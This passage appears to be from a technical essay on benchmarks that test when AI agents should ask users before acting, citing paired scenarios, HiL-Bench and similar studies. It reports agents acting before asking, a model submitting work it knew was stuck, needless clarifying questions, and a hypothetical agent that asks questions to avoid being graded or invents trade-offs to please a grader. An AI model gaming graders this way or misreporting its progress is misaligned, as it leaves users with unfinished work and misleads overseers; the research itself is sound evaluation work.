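A developer can use pairs of tasks to test whether an agent responds to decisions or to topics. In one version of the Lisbon task, the cheap flight is non-refundable and lands 40 minutes before the opening. In the other, it is refundable and lands the night before, and everything else stays the same. Only the first version calls for a handback. If the agent writes "it's your call" in both, it is responding to the topic of flights rather than to the decision.

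An agent should get credit only if it is right on both halves, asking in the one that calls for a handback and not asking in the other. An agent that always asks or never asks then scores zero. An agent that can't tell the halves apart, and asks with the same probability p in each, is right on both with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Pochampally built 48 such pairs and showed why they are needed. A crude rule that reacted to words like "permanently" agreed with human annotators on 69.1% of all scenarios, better than eight of the ten models tested. But it changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models changed theirs in 46% to 71%. In some other scenarios, the wording doesn't match the danger, as when an agent "permanently deletes" a disposable cache file or merely "removes" a thesis.

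Good pairs are hard to write. When Pochampally reviewed the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility, 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. On the clean pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions fell from 42 percentage points to 12.

The newest models do well on some pairs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to do things like cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when one or two reservations matched. When the search displayed one reservation but reported a total of two, earlier models still acted in 54% of runs, compared with 80% when there was only one. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra acted in at least 96% of runs with one reservation and never when the search counted or listed a second.

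But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, those three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can't look up anything that distinguishes a case with one match from a case with several, it must act equally often in both until it asks its first question. More training can only make it ask more often in both cases. The remedy is a search tool that reports every match.

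### How current models score

HiL-Bench is the benchmark with the most up-to-date scores. In the original tests, models solved 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked a similar share of relevant questions but found only 14% of the blockers.

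Scores have since risen sharply. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3%, GPT-6 Astra 65.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 77.3%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Agents can hardly ever solve a task without resolving its blockers, so recall must have improved substantially. Precision may not have improved, because a model could get the same score by asking about everything. Every task has blockers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can avoid asking questions when none are needed.

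Other benchmarks include clear tasks as well:

- In Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues' *Ambig-DS* (2026), agents build statistical models from data, and the instructions sometimes leave out what to predict or how the result will be scored. With a prompt that discouraged needless questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of tasks with an unclear target and on none of the clear ones. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked when the scoring method was missing.
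- *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that agents changed records before asking in 38.8% of ambiguous runs. Needless questions ranged from 2.6% to 17.3% by model.
- In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents work on websites for simulated users with different habits. On information tasks, where users most often left requirements out, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of runs.

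Results depend on what counts as one handback. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) counts whole tasks, so an agent that asks one useful question and nine unnecessary ones gets full credit. HiL-Bench counts each question, which is closer to what the user experiences.

They also depend on how common decision points are. In Pochampally's scenarios, annotators wanted the agent to stop in slightly more than half of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped in about 60% of those and in 21% of the others, so about 77% of its stops were ones the annotators wanted. If only one task in ten called for a stop, the same stopping rates would lower that share to 24%.

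A more serious gap is that these benchmarks mostly measure clarifying questions. HiL-Bench requires every blocker to have one unambiguous resolution that the simulated human already has, which rules out choices like the Lisbon one. Pochampally's scenarios come closer because they treat permission separately. But the three computer science students who labelled them often disagreed about whether an agent should act. For decisions that depend on values, "needed" may have to mean that most users in that position would have wanted to be asked.

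### How an agent could learn the wrong lesson

An agent might learn to ask questions to avoid having its work graded. Suppose it has a 30% chance of fixing a bug, and the grader gives +1 for a fix and −1 for a failure. Its expected score for trying is −0.4. If asking a question ends the exercise with a score of 0, the agent scores better by asking "Which approach would you prefer?" and stopping, which leaves the user with the bug and a decision they can't make. The exercise should therefore continue after the user replies, and the grade should depend on the finished work. If the user answers "whichever works", the agent still has to attempt the fix, and its expected score is −0.4 minus a penalty for the needless question.

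The agent might also learn to write handbacks without learning to recognise decisions. If a grader rewards two options, a named risk and a closing question, the agent will supply them, even if that means inventing a trade-off between two identical seats. Paired tests expose this, but an agent trained on pairs could learn to rely on telltale words, as the keyword rule did. Developers should keep some subjects out of training and test on those.

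Recognising a decision doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. All ten models Pochampally tested asked less often when they had to carry out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Trinh and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Training on quiz-like questions about when to ask may therefore improve the quiz answers more than the behaviour. Training has to include real tool use, and often a long stretch of work before the decision appears. In Trinh and colleagues' database problems, Opus found 61% of the blockers when it could explore, but only 11% when it saw just the task description.

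Simulated users are a problem for nearly all of this research because they are so easy to deal with. The one in HiL-Bench returns either the exact missing value or "irrelevant question". Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, which had been told what the user meant. Real people misremember, answer a different question or reply "up to you". PersonaCUABench captures some of this, although its users are simulated too. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four personas said 2025 or 2026. The website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. On information tasks, when an agent asked about something the user had left out, the finished work met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases.

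When an agent hands back a decision, a simulated user looks up a preference that somebody wrote down beforehand, but a real user may have to form one on the spot, and may do so badly if the message is confusing. An agent trained only on simulated users therefore gets no signal that its question was hard to answer. Developers could test for this fairly cheaply by giving a few hundred of an agent's handbacks to people who actually face the choice, then asking them a day later what they thought they had agreed to.
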